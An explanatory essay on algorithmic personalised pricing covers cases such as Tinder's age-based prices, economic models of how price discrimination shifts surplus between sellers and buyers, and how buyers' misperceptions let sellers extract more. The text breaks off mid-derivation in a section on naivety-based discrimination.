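# Personalised pricing by algorithm and the exploitation of vulnerable consumers

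## What a personalised price is and how it is set

A personalised price is one that depends on data about the individual buyer. Sellers have long charged people different prices. Market traders haggled, and *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026) dates the single price for every customer only to the middle and late 1800s. But sellers can now know more about each buyer. An online shop may hold a record of a customer's purchases, location, device and browsing, and software can use it to set a price while the page loads. Economists treat personalised pricing as a form of price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for the same thing according to what they are willing to pay. American campaigners often call it surveillance pricing.

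The dating app Tinder is a well-documented case. For *Tinder charges older people more*, an investigation by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, 60 people signed up to the app in February and March 2020 and noted the price of a month of Tinder Plus, its paid version. One woman under 30 saw a price of 6.99 Australian dollars, while a man over 50 saw $34.37, almost five times as much. On average, the over-30s saw prices more than double those of the under-30s. The man and the woman also differed in gender and sexuality, but a similar British test, Which?'s *Tinder's unfair pricing algorithm exposed* (2022), found no evidence that either affected the price. It did find that people aged 30 to 49 were likely to pay 48% more than younger ones for a year's subscription.

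Age did not explain all the differences in Tinder's prices. Among Australians under 30, prices ranged from $6.99 to $16.71 in no pattern that CHOICE could find. European regulators later established that Tinder personalised prices automatically, though by then it had dropped the age-based ones, according to the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets' *Tinder to inform consumers about price personalization*. Tinder had earlier defended age-based prices in a Californian court on the ground that younger people are "more budget-constrained", which is a claim about what different people will pay.

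### Willingness to pay, cost and surplus

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a given buyer would still buy. Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, a briefing from two American advocacy groups, point out that willingness to pay often reflects necessity and desperation as well as what the buyer can afford. For example, a person with little money may be willing to pay a great deal for a taxi to a hospital.

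The marginal cost is what the seller spends to supply one more unit, which is close to nothing for an app subscription. The seller's profit on a sale is the price minus the marginal cost, leaving aside fixed costs such as writing the app. Consumer surplus is what the purchases are worth to the buyers minus what they paid.

Suppose that an app costs $1 a month to supply to each user, and that three people are willing to pay up to $30, $16 and $8 a month for it. If the seller has to charge a uniform price, meaning the same price for every buyer at a given time, its sensible options are $30, which brings one sale and a profit of $29, $16, which brings two sales and a profit of $30, or $8, which brings three sales and a profit of $21. It therefore charges $16. The first buyer would have paid $30 and so keeps a surplus of $14, while the second breaks even. The third goes without the app, despite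 being willing to pay more than the $1 it costs to supply.

With a uniform price, the seller therefore misses out on the extra $14 that the first buyer would have paid and the $7 of profit it would have made from the third. If the seller could charge the three buyers $30, $16 and $8 respectively, its profit would rise from $30 to $51. All three would have the app, and consumer surplus would be zero.

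Personalising prices takes more than data, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) list three conditions for it in *Personalised Pricing*. The seller must be able to tell buyers apart. It must have enough market power to price above marginal cost, or a rival would undercut the $30 price. Resale must also be impractical, or the person who paid $8 would buy three subscriptions and resell two. Online sellers often meet all three conditions, they argue, and plane tickets and hotel rooms are hard to resell.

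### Pigou's three degrees

The economist Arthur Pigou sorted price discrimination into three degrees in 1920, and economists still use the labels, with some grumbling.

First-degree price discrimination means charging each buyer the most he or she is willing to pay, as in the $30, $16 and $8 above. No real seller manages this, but among the traditional examples, a market trader who sizes up each customer and haggles accordingly comes closest.

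Under second-degree price discrimination everybody faces the same menu, and buyers sort themselves by what they pick from it. Cinema popcorn is cheaper per gram in the large box. The cinema needs to know nothing about who is hungry. (Pigou himself had something else in mind, a rough approximation to the first degree. The menu reading came decades later.)

In third-degree price discrimination, a seller charges a different price to each group it can recognise. Students, for example, pay less for a ticket when they show a student card. Dividing buyers into groups in this way is called segmentation.

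A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare criticises the numbering of the three degrees of price discrimination because it doesn't follow how much the seller knows about the buyer. The seller knows everything in the first degree, nothing in the second and something in the third.

Personalised pricing starts as third-degree price discrimination and moves towards first-degree. A student discount treats all students alike, though some are rich. An online seller can divide students further by neighbourhood and device, as Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe, and charge the richer ones more. As the groups become smaller and more alike, the seller can set each price closer to the most that people in the group would pay. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, expects real systems to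 stop well short of charging each person the most they would pay, because the systems' estimates are imperfect and competition usually limits what sellers can charge.

### Prices that differ for other reasons

Two people can see different prices, or spend different amounts, without either of them having a personalised price.

A dynamic price changes with demand, supply or time but is the same for everyone at any given moment. Airlines, for example, raise fares as a plane fills up. Buyers sometimes cannot tell this from personalisation. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the case of a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the ticket price has gone up. The plane may have filled up since the first visit, or the airline may have recognised the traveller and taken the return visit as a sign that they are serious about buying.

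Current disputes involve the same ambiguity. In June 2026 the American group Consumer Reports published a test in which volunteers requested identical Uber and Lyft rides at the same time. Hedges (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 55 people got 29 different prices on one Kansas City route. Uber and Lyft attributed the gaps to market conditions, not personal data. That explanation is hard to reconcile with requests made within seconds of each other, but the test cannot show which data, if any, caused the gaps. *Are You Paying More Than Your Neighbor?* records a similar answer from Delta Air Lines, which said in August 2025 that its AI prices reflect demand, fuel costs and how routes perform. The FTC considers the extent of personalised pricing "not well understood", and in October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to disclose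 whether they use personal data to set prices, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices*.

A seller may also vary prices at random to learn how buyers react. The American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative found that the grocery service Instacart offered the same box of corn flakes, from the same Safeway store at the same time, for $2.99, $3.49 and $3.69. Instacart denied that this was surveillance pricing and ended the programme. Amazon gave a similar explanation in 2000, after customers noticed that DVDs became cheaper once they deleted their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise returning visitors. Amazon said the prices were random tests and refunded those who had paid more. A truly random price is not personalised, because it does not depend on anything about the buyer, but random pricing is the usual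 way for a seller to gather the information it needs to personalise prices later.

A personalised discount is a form of personalised price. The Star's *Tinder to provide EU users with more clarity on prices* (2024) reports that Tinder used software to identify users who showed little interest at the standard price and offered them a lower one. A shop that lists an item at $30 and sends half its customers a $10 coupon charges the same amounts as if it had set prices of $20 and $30. Describing the difference as a discount reduces people's objections only somewhat. In a 2016 Dutch survey of 1,233 people by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, more than 80% found online price discrimination unacceptable to some degree, and about 65% still did when the question described it as a discount.

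Sellers can also steer customers by showing different people different products. In 2012 it emerged that the travel site Orbitz was directing Mac users towards more expensive hotels, after finding that they were about 40% more likely to book four- or five-star ones. Steering can raise what a person spends without changing the price of any room, and it relies on the same data and sort of prediction as personalised pricing.

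### From data to price

Setting a personalised price begins with collecting data. The seller's own site records past purchases, items left in the basket, time spent on each page and even mouse movements. More comes from data brokers, who buy, combine and resell records from elsewhere. Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, explains what sellers can infer from some of this data. A postcode hints at income. A customer who arrives by searching for one exact model may need it urgently, while one who comes from a coupon site is probably looking for a deal. Opening many product pages in one visit suggests that the customer is comparing prices.

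Buyers rarely learn that a price has been personalised. In March 2026, however, the Washington Post disclosed this in emails telling subscribers their renewal price, to comply with a new New York law. Gizmodo's *Washington Post Sued Over Alleged Surveillance Pricing After Subscription Prices Jump Dramatically* quotes the notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Subscribers have since sued. Courthouse News' *Washington Post hit with class action over 'surveillance pricing' scheme* lists the data they say the newspaper used to profile them, including reading habits, income, location and device.

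Next the seller groups or scores its customers. A group can be as broad as "teachers" or as narrow as Spivack's hypothetical example of new parents who earn over $80,000 and buy groceries online at least once a month. A score gives each person a number. Instacart holds a patent, granted in 2025, on computing an individual shopper's sensitivity to price from app use and from cameras and weight sensors on shopping trolleys, though the patent alone doesn't show that the company uses this method.

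The seller then has to predict how likely such a customer is to buy at each price it might ask. Ordinary sales records are a poor guide. If everyone has always seen $20, the seller can learn very little from them about demand at $15 or $25, so sellers run price tests. In an A/B test, half the customers see one price and half another for a fixed period. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that shows more and more customers whichever price is earning most as results come in. Running either test separately for each group or score lets the seller estimate how demand falls as the price rises for that kind of person.

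Last, the software picks the price with the highest expected profit. In symbols, it chooses p to

maximise (p − c) × Pr(buy | p, x)

Here p is the price, c is the marginal cost, and x is everything the seller knows about the buyer. The profit from a sale is p − c. Pr(buy | p, x) is the probability that a person with data x buys at price p, which is the probability that they are willing to pay at least p. Raising the price increases the profit from a sale but lowers the probability of making one, and the seller's best price balances the two.

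Take the app that costs $1 to supply, and two customers whose data lead to different predictions:

| Price | Profit if sold | Chance that Ana buys | Expected profit from Ana | Chance that Ben buys | Expected profit from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 | 50% | $4.50 | 40% | $3.60 |
| $20 | $19 | 40% | $7.60 | 10% | $1.90 |
| $30 | $29 | 10% | $2.90 | 2% | $0.58 |

The software quotes Ana $20 and Ben $10. The two are almost equally likely to buy at $10, but Ana's price is double Ben's because her chance of buying hardly drops between $10 and $20, while his falls sharply. In general, if the probability of buying changes smoothly with price, the mark-up p − c at the most profitable price equals that probability divided by the rate at which it falls as the price rises. The software therefore quotes higher prices to people who are less put off by a price increase.

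The formula also covers older kinds of pricing. If the seller ignores x, the formula gives one uniform price, which for Ana and Ben would be $20 each. If x is only a student card, the result is third-degree price discrimination. If x revealed exactly how much a customer was willing to pay, the probability of a sale would be 1 up to that amount and 0 above it, so the best price would be that amount. This would be first-degree price discrimination. Working systems also use inputs such as stock levels, the season and competitors' prices, and a careful firm will also consider the customers it might lose for good.

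Some differences between buyers affect the price through c instead. A bad driver costs an insurer more, and the FTC accepts that insurance and credit prices necessarily depend on the individual for this reason. But an insurer can also use the other factor. Hedges cites a 2015 Consumer Reports investigation of car insurance, which found that companies set premiums partly by how large an increase a customer would tolerate, regardless of the risk of a claim.

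Pr(buy | p, x) does not show why a person would pay. Ana may earn a good salary and love the product, or she may need it tonight. She may not know that a rival sells it for half as much, or she may never argue about a price. Hedges lists strong desire, urgent need and a reluctance to negotiate as possible meanings of a high willingness to pay. If the predicted probabilities are the same, the price is $20 in every case.

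Nobody at the firm has to know the reason, either. In 2012 the office supplier Staples charged online customers less if they had a competing shop within about 20 miles. Customers on lower incomes paid more on average as a result, though Staples apparently did not intend this. Other methods target the reason deliberately. A patent that IBM obtained in 2021, now owned by the delivery company DoorDash, describes monitoring a person's online communications to work out how much they already know about a product's price, and adjusting the price they see to match.

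Few people would object to a seller charging more to customers who simply like its product more, but most people see charging more to those who are desperate or don't know any better as different. The calculation is identical in both cases, so the question is which of a person's reasons for being willing to pay more a seller may use.

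## Who gains and who loses when each buyer pays a different price

Charging three app users $30, $16 and $8 brought in a buyer whom the uniform price had shut out, but it left no buyer with any surplus. Different prices can also leave buyers better off than a uniform price would, or worse off without helping the seller. A slightly larger example shows the full range of outcomes.

In this example, a monopolist sells a product that costs 30 per unit to supply. Its buyers fall into four groups of equal size, which we call the 100s, the 80s, the 60s and the 40s after the most each buyer in the group would pay. The totals below count each group as one buyer, so a sale to half of the 60s counts as half a sale.

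Suppose a product costs 30 to supply and four buyers value it at 100, 80, 60 and 40. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, its profit is 70 at a price of 100, 100 at a price of 80, 90 at a price of 60 and 40 at a price of 40. It therefore charges 80, and two of the four buyers go without. The buyer who values the product at 100 keeps a surplus of 20, and the one who values it at 80 breaks even. Profit and consumer surplus add up to 120. They would add up to 160 if everyone had the product, because the other two buyers value it at 30 and 10 more than it costs to supply.

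Under first-degree price discrimination everyone buys, profit rises to 160 and consumer surplus falls to zero.

### Why sales have to rise

Real sellers have less precise information. A student card, for example, might separate buyers who value the product at 60 or 40 from everyone else. The seller then keeps its price of 80 for the general public and charges students 60, which earns more from them than charging 40 would. It makes three sales and a profit of 130. Consumer surplus is still 20, because buyers who value the product at 60 pay exactly that, but nobody pays more than before.

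Other information does harm. Suppose the seller's data sort buyers into two segments. The first contains all the 100s, 35% of the 80s, half of the 60s and all the 40s, and its most profitable price is 100. The second contains the remaining 80s and 60s, and its most profitable price is 60. Profit rises to 104.5, so the seller will use the data. Consumer surplus falls from 20 to 13 and total surplus falls from 120 to 117.5, even though sales rise from 2 to 2.15.

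The total falls because some of the product goes to buyers who value it less than others who go without. A uniform price always sells to the buyers who value the product most. With two prices, a buyer who values it at 80 but faces a price of 100 goes without, while a buyer who values it at 60 and faces a price of 60 buys. If the number of sales stays the same, swaps like this can only lower the total, so price discrimination can raise the total only if it increases sales. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, trace this condition to Schmalensee (1981) and Varian (1985). An increase in sales is necessary but not sufficient, as the two segments above show. Pigou had found that if two segments have straight-line demand and both would buy at the uniform price, charging them different prices leaves sales unchanged, so the total falls.

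A regulator can see prices and sales, but not what each buyer is willing to pay. Thereze and Vaidya work out how much a regulator can infer from these, assuming that demand has not changed and that the seller sets the most profitable prices. Their reasoning can be applied to the harmful case above, where the regulator sees two sales at 80 beforehand, then one sale at 100 and 1.15 sales at 60. Buyers who now pay 100 lose 20 each, so the segment facing the higher price loses at least 20 in total. Those who now pay 60 gain at most 20 each, or 23 in total, so buyers overall might seem to have gained. But the seller chose 60 for that segment, and a higher price would have earned more if most people in it had been willing to pay nearly 80. Their total gain is therefore at most about 17.6, which is less than the 20 lost by the other segment, so buyers as a whole must have lost.

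### The triangle of possible outcomes

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out how far segmentation can change profit and consumer surplus. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below what the best uniform price earns, because the seller can always ignore its data. The two can't add up to more than the total surplus generated when everyone who values the product above its cost buys it. These limits enclose a triangle on a graph of surplus against profit. The paper proves that every point in the triangle can be reached by some way of grouping buyers, with the seller charging a most profitable price in each segment.

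In the example, the corners of the triangle, written as (consumer surplus, profit), are (0, 160), (0, 100) and (60, 100). First-degree price discrimination gives (0, 160).

At (0, 100) buyers lose their surplus and the seller gains nothing. One segment contains all the buyers willing to pay 100, 40% of those willing to pay 80, 80% of those willing to pay 60 and all of those willing to pay 40. The seller charges this segment 100. A price of 80 would earn the same from it, so the outcome depends on the seller choosing the higher price. The other segment contains the remaining buyers willing to pay 80 or 60, and the seller charges it 80. Everyone who buys pays the most they are willing to pay, and sales drop to 1.6.

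The remaining corner, (60, 100), is the best that buyers can do. Everyone gets the product, and all of the 40 that the uniform price wasted goes to buyers. The grouping looks odd:

| Buyers | Share who pay 40 | Share who pay 60 | Share who pay 80 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100s | 21.4% | 78.6% | none | 55.7 |
| The 80s | 8.6% | 41.4% | 50% | 68.3 |
| The 60s | 20% | 80% | none | 56 |
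| The 40s | 100% | none | none | 40 |

The seller would charge 40 in a segment containing only buyers who value the product at 40. A few buyers with higher valuations can be added, and will also pay 40, up to the point where the seller would rather raise the price. With the shares in the table, this segment contains 1.5 buyers and earns the seller a profit of 15. Prices of 60, 80 or 100 would also earn 15, so the seller cannot do better than 40. The segment that pays 60 is built the same way, and prices of 60 and 80 would both earn 60 there. The remaining buyers, who value the product at 80, pay 80 and bring in 25. The seller's total profit is 15 + 60 + 25 = 100, the same as at the uniform price.

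Points inside the triangle are mixtures of the corners. If a random half of the buyers are grouped as they would be for one corner and the rest as they would be for another, the result lies midway between the two. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to the original article's secondary claim that one segment per price is always enough, but these do not affect the triangle result.

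A profit-seeking seller would not choose the grouping that gives buyers 60. Building it takes detailed data, which the seller could instead use to separate buyers who value the product at 100 from those who value it at 40, and make up to 160 instead of 100. Someone else would have to control what data the seller sees. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives sellers data chosen to benefit consumers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator. The company would still have to assign buyers with identical valuations to different prices at random. Two people who both value the product at 80 might pay 40 and 80, and the difference would be hard to justify to the one who paid more.

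The theorem rules out any general claim that personalised prices help or harm buyers, but it gives no reason to expect one point in the triangle over another. When the seller controls the data, it has an incentive to push the outcome towards (0, 160).

### Rival sellers

Competition limits what a seller can gain from data about buyers. Suppose two firms sell different versions of a product, each costing the seller 30, and both know what every buyer would pay for either version. One buyer values the first version at 100 and the second at 90. The second firm will cut its price as low as 30 to win the sale, which would give the buyer a surplus of 60. The first firm has to match that surplus, so it can charge no more than 40. If the buyer valued the second version at only 50, the first firm could charge 80. As long as the second version is worth at least 30 to the buyer, the price is the cost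 plus the difference between the two valuations. If it is worth less, the second firm cannot compete and the first can charge 100, as a monopolist would.

Thisse and Vives set out the best-known model of personalised pricing in 1988, and Rhodes and Zhou (2024) describe it in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*. Buyers are spread evenly along a line of length 1 with a firm at each end, and they prefer the nearer firm in proportion to how much nearer it is. Everybody buys, and costs are zero. If each firm has to set a uniform price, both charge 1. If they can personalise prices, a buyer at distance x from the nearer firm pays it 1 − 2x, because the farther firm offers its version at cost. Nobody pays more than 1, and buyers in the middle pay almost nothing. The average price is a half, so personalised pricing halves the firms' profits. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) point out in *Voluntary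 Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* that both firms would be better off if they could commit to uniform prices, but both personalise their prices when they are free to do so.

Many later papers assume that personalised pricing intensifies competition and so benefits buyers, but Rhodes and Zhou find that this depends on market coverage, the share of potential buyers who buy from any firm at uniform prices. If everyone buys, personalised pricing lowers profits and raises total consumer surplus under fairly standard assumptions about how tastes vary, though some buyers still lose. In the Thisse and Vives model, nobody pays more than the uniform price because buyers' preferences are spread evenly between the firms. If more buyers have only a weak preference, firms compete harder for them and the uniform price is lower, so people with a strong preference for one firm pay more when prices are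 personalised.

If uniform prices exclude enough buyers, the effects of personalised pricing reverse, so that it raises profits and lowers consumer surplus. Rhodes and Zhou simulated two competing firms with several common distributions of buyers' valuations. In three of them, personalised pricing began to raise profits once uniform prices excluded 11% to 18% of buyers, depending on the distribution, and began to harm buyers overall once that share reached 18% to 29%. Between the two thresholds, both firms and buyers gained. With a fourth distribution, the exponential, buyers lost overall as soon as uniform prices excluded anyone.

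Coverage matters because rising costs can eliminate a buyer's next best option. The buyer who values the two versions at 100 and 90 pays 40 when the cost is 30 and 80 when it is 70. This buyer bears the whole increase, whereas firms that charge uniform prices absorb part of it. At a cost of 95, the second version is no longer worth supplying to this buyer, so the firm with the first version can charge 100. High costs and low coverage thus make competitors something like local monopolists.

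A product that nearly everyone buys from some supplier, such as electricity, is closer to the case in which personalised pricing helps buyers, while a paid dating app, which most people do without, is closer to the case in which it harms them. Coverage, the share of potential buyers who buy, also rises with the number of competing firms. The model assumes that firms know every buyer's tastes perfectly, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

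If only some firms have the data to personalise prices, buyers can be worse off than if all firms had it or none did. Rhodes and Zhou suggest that it may sometimes be worth forcing a firm with better data to share it with rivals, or banning that firm from personalising prices. They also find that if firms can freely enter and leave the market, personalised pricing leads to the efficient number of firms and benefits buyers in the long run.

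### What buyers reveal and hide

Besides accepting or refusing a price, buyers can affect what the seller knows. Ali and colleagues study buyers who can prove facts about themselves but don't have to.

The option to disclose never helps buyers against a monopolist if they can only reveal everything or nothing. A buyer who reveals that the product is worth 60 to them pays 60, and one who reveals a value of 100 pays 100, so neither keeps any surplus. Anyone willing to pay more than the price for silent buyers therefore stays silent. Because the silent buyers include all the most valuable customers, the seller has no reason to charge them less than the uniform price of 80. Buyers do even worse if the seller assumes that everyone who stays silent values the product at 100. It then charges silent buyers 100, nobody gains from silence, and consumer surplus is zero.

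Buyers can do better if they can prove roughly how much they would pay without revealing the exact amount. Suppose that buyers' valuations, the most they would pay, are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that the product costs nothing to supply. With a uniform price, the seller charges 50, average profit is 25 and average consumer surplus is 12.5. Now suppose buyers can prove that their valuation lies in a range, such as 50 to 100, 25 to 50, and so on down. The most profitable price in each range is the lowest valuation in it, so everyone buys. Average consumer surplus rises to 16.7 and average profit to 33.3, and nobody is charged more than the old price of 50. The seller must be able to check the proof, or buyers would claim to be in a lower range. The scheme also needs coordination, because worse outcomes are possible in the same model.

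When firms compete, all-or-nothing disclosure is enough to protect buyers if they can choose separately for each firm. On the Thisse and Vives line, a buyer who lives close to one firm reveals their position to the distant firm and hides it from the near one. The distant firm cuts its price to cost. The near firm knows only that the buyer is close by and charges half the uniform price. Buyers in the middle reveal their position to both firms and pay even less. Ali and colleagues conclude that a choice between tracking and no tracking can protect buyers in a competitive market but not against a monopolist.

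Some buyers can move themselves into a cheaper segment. Players have used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to get the prices that the games shop Steam charges in poorer countries. Low prices can survive this switching. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, find that when moving is free, profit stays at its uniform-price level, nobody pays more than the uniform price, and total consumer surplus can be anywhere from the uniform-price level to the maximum. In the four-group example, profit is 100 and consumer surplus is between 20 and 60.

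Buyers can't gain by switching segments under the odd grouping in the table. In the segment that pays 40, the seller earns 15 at any of four prices. If one more buyer willing to pay 100 joins, 100 becomes the most profitable price, so that buyer gains nothing. For the same reason, a buyer willing to pay 80 can't gain by joining the segment that pays 60. This holds only if the seller's software changes the price when a single buyer joins. If each buyer is too small to affect the price, buyers move into any cheaper segment and only the uniform price remains.

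The protection also weakens as switching becomes more costly. Kuang and colleagues show that buyers can then end up paying more than the uniform price again, and that at a high enough cost the whole triangle of outcomes is possible again. They note that the cost can also represent buyers' failure to notice a better deal unless the saving is large. The ability to switch therefore protects attentive buyers more reliably than inattentive ones.

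Buyers might do better by agreeing among themselves on how to be grouped. *A Theory of Stable Market Segmentations* (2022) studies groupings that can withstand such agreements and finds that no other grouping would make all buyers better off. But Kuang and colleagues observe that such groupings can raise the seller's profit and leave some buyers worse off than the uniform price would.

Buyers' attempts to hide how much they would pay can also backfire. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller that watches which friends discuss a product online and assumes that those who discuss it a lot have similar tastes. If one friend buys at a high price, the seller infers that the other would too. In the model, only people with a high willingness to pay try to avoid this by talking less. They enjoy the conversation less, and the seller adjusts its prices because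 it expects them to hold back, so they can end up worse off than if they had not tried. The seller's revenue hardly changes.

### Whether richer people pay more

Richer consumers don't always pay more under personalised pricing, although Rhodes and Zhou call it common wisdom that they do. They pay more only if they are willing to pay more and prices rise with willingness to pay, and neither condition always holds.

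Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024), in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, argue that willingness to pay is a reasonable guide to wealth when it varies mostly because people differ in their ability to pay. It is plausible that willingness to pay for a cinema ticket reflects wealth, but much less so for a taxi to a hospital, where the sickest passengers may be willing to pay the most.

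Prices don't always rise with willingness to pay. In the grouping that maximises consumer surplus, buyers willing to pay 100 pay an average of 55.7, while those willing to pay 80 pay 68.3. The buyers willing to pay 100 receive 44.3 of the total surplus of 60, and those willing to pay 40 receive none. When firms compete, the price depends on how much more a buyer values their first choice than their second. At a cost of 30, someone who values two versions at 100 and 90 pays 40, while someone who values them at 60 and 35 pays 55. Rhodes and Zhou accept that choosy buyers, who pay more, are likely to be rich. But people who value both versions highly are also likely to be rich, and they pay less.

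Staples based prices on distance, which meant that poorer customers paid more on average. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that this kind of pricing can reinforce economic inequality.

Segmentation can be designed to favour people with a low willingness to pay. Augias and colleagues show that if this concern is strong enough, the best method is to work upwards from the bottom, giving each kind of buyer in turn the lowest prices that the seller will accept. Applied to the four groups, the method produces the following surpluses:

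| | Uniform price | Largest total surplus | Priority to low willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of the 100s | 20 | 44.3 | 12.5 |
| Surplus of the 80s | 0 | 11.7 | 15 |
| Surplus of the 60s | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Surplus of the 40s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total consumer surplus | 20 | 60 | 37.5 |
| Profit | 100 | 100 | 122.5 |

Average prices now rise with willingness to pay, from 40 for buyers willing to pay 40 to 87.5 for those willing to pay 100. Buyers willing to pay 60 or 80 do better than under either alternative, and those willing to pay 100 do worse. The seller also gains, because it can more easily charge high-value buyers more once they are separated from low-value ones. Using personalised prices to redistribute may therefore mean a higher profit for the seller and a smaller total surplus for buyers. The policy redistributes from rich to poor only if the buyers willing to pay 100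 are rich. They could instead be ill, in which case ill people would pay the highest prices.

All of these models assume that willingness to pay measures what a buyer gets from a product. Bergemann and colleagues assume that consumers know their own valuations, as do Rhodes and Zhou. Suppose that one of the buyers willing to pay 100 is mistaken, and the product is worth only 50 to them. At the uniform price of 80, their surplus in the models is 20, but they actually lose 30. Under first-degree price discrimination, they pay 100 and lose 50, but their surplus in the models is zero.

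## When buyers are willing to pay because they are mistaken

Suppose Clara and Dan would each pay up to 100 for a product that costs 30 to supply. It is worth 100 to Clara but only 60 to Dan, who overestimates how often he will use it. At a uniform price of 80, Clara gains 20 and Dan loses 20. If the seller personalises its prices and charges each 100, Clara breaks even and Dan loses 40.

Dan's purchase still creates value, because the product is worth 60 to him and costs 30 to supply. If it were worth only 20 to him, the sale would destroy 10 in value. At a price of 100, the seller would make 70 and Dan would lose 80.

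Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that economists usually attribute willingness to pay to preferences and budgets, but that it also depends on misperceptions, which are buyers' errors about what a product is worth to them or will cost them. For example, two people may get the same benefit from a gym and both go at most once a month, but if one of them expects to go every week, that person will pay more for membership.

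Errors about cost have the same effect. Bar-Gill gives the example of a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 charge for each late payment. Suppose the card is worth $60 to a customer who will pay late twice, and so will pay $100 for it. If the customer expects never to pay late, the card seems to cost only $50, so the customer takes it and ends up $40 worse off.

The seller doesn't have to know about any of this, because Dan's 100 earns it as much as Clara's.

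### How errors change the case for personalised prices

The four groups of buyers in the previous section, the 100s, 80s, 60s and 40s, all knew what the product was worth to them. This section adds a group of 20s, who should not buy the product because it costs 30 to supply, and assumes that everybody overestimates its value by 20. The 100s would therefore pay 120 and the 20s would pay 40. The most profitable uniform price is 80 with or without the error. The table gives consumer surplus based on the product's true value to the buyers.

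| | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate buyers, uniform price | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Accurate buyers, first-degree price discrimination | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Buyers who overestimate by 20, uniform price | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Buyers who overestimate by 20, first-degree price discrimination | 250 | −100 | 150 |

At the uniform price of 80, the error raises total surplus because it leads consumers who value the product at 60 to buy it, and the product is worth more to them than it costs to supply. But each of these consumers loses 20 by buying, while the seller makes 50 on each sale.

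Personalised prices then raise profit by another 100, all of it at the buyers' expense. Total surplus stays at 150 because selling to the 40s adds 10 and selling to the 20s subtracts 10. With a second group of 20s, the total would fall. Bar-Gill finds more generally that when buyers overestimate a product, price discrimination hurts them more than it hurts buyers who value it accurately, and it may raise or lower total surplus.

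If some buyers are willing to pay 20 for a product only because they are mistaken about it, a uniform price of 80 protects them by keeping them from buying it. Personalised pricing removes that protection when it offers them a lower price, even though it is usually defended for opening the market to people who could not afford a uniform price.

### Buyers who undervalue a product

People also underestimate what a product is worth to them. Someone who thinks a product is worth 50, when it is worth 100 to them, will not buy it at 80. At a personalised price of 50 they buy it and gain 50, and the seller makes 20. Bar-Gill suggests that this happens in health insurance, because people underestimate their future medical costs.

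If everyone in the example underestimates the product's value by 20, the most profitable uniform price is 60. The 100s gain 40, the 80s gain 20 and nobody else buys. With first-degree price discrimination, the 100s pay 80, the 80s pay 60 and the 60s pay 40, so each group gains 20. Consumer surplus is still 60, but 20 of it shifts from the 100s to the 60s, and profit rises from 60 to 90. Bar-Gill finds that, in general, price discrimination raises total surplus when buyers underestimate a product, but buyers as a whole may gain or lose.

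A rule against using buyers' errors to set prices would block some discounts that help people. Suppose a buyer would pay only 50 for a product that is worth 100 to them. A seller that tracked willingness to pay perfectly would charge 50, leaving the buyer with a gain of 50. Correcting the buyer's error might not help them either, because the seller would then raise the price to 100 and the gain would disappear.

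Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common, because sellers have good reason to encourage them and to correct underestimates. But he acknowledges that a seller that exaggerates the merits of its own product may reduce demand for a rival's, and that sellers can't inflate demand for everything at once, because people have limited money.

### Why competitors leave hidden fees alone

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a rival often doesn't win Dan's custom by telling him the truth.

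In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but they end up spending $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80, so Hilton just covers its costs. A rival called Transparent could charge $100 with free extras and warn travellers about Hilton's extra charges.

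But a traveller who hears the warning has a better option than Transparent. They can book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. If they would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, the stay costs them the equivalent of $90. Transparent would pay for the advertising and gain no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Educating customers makes them less profitable, so no firm wants to do it.

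They also cite surveys suggesting that few people know about such costs. Only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. In a British survey from 2000, about half of respondents said they had no idea what their own bank charged for common services.

Hilton loses $20 on every guest who takes the $80 room and avoids the extras. It would like to turn these guests away, but Gabaix and Laibson assume it can't identify them. With enough personal data, it could offer the $80 rate only to people who are likely to buy the extras.

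### What a firm does when it knows who is naive

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study firms that use data to learn how likely each customer is to be naive and can offer different terms accordingly. They call customers naive if they run up charges they did not expect, and sophisticated if they predict their own behaviour correctly.

They begin with the example of a bank that charges one fee for an account and another for overdrafts, neither of which costs it anything to provide. (They set the overdraft fee per dollar overdrawn, but a fee per overdraft is easier to picture.) Everyone values a basic account at $3. Everyone also expects to make two overdrafts if they are free, and 2 − a overdrafts if the fee is a dollars. Sophisticated customers make as many as they expect. Naive customers make two more, perhaps because they mistime their bills, and get no value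 from the extra two.

A higher overdraft fee brings in an extra 2a from each naive customer. But it also puts customers off overdrafts that they would have found useful, and the bank must lower the account fee to make up for this, at a net cost of a²/2 per customer. If a share α of customers are naive, the bank chooses a to

maximise 2αa − a²/2

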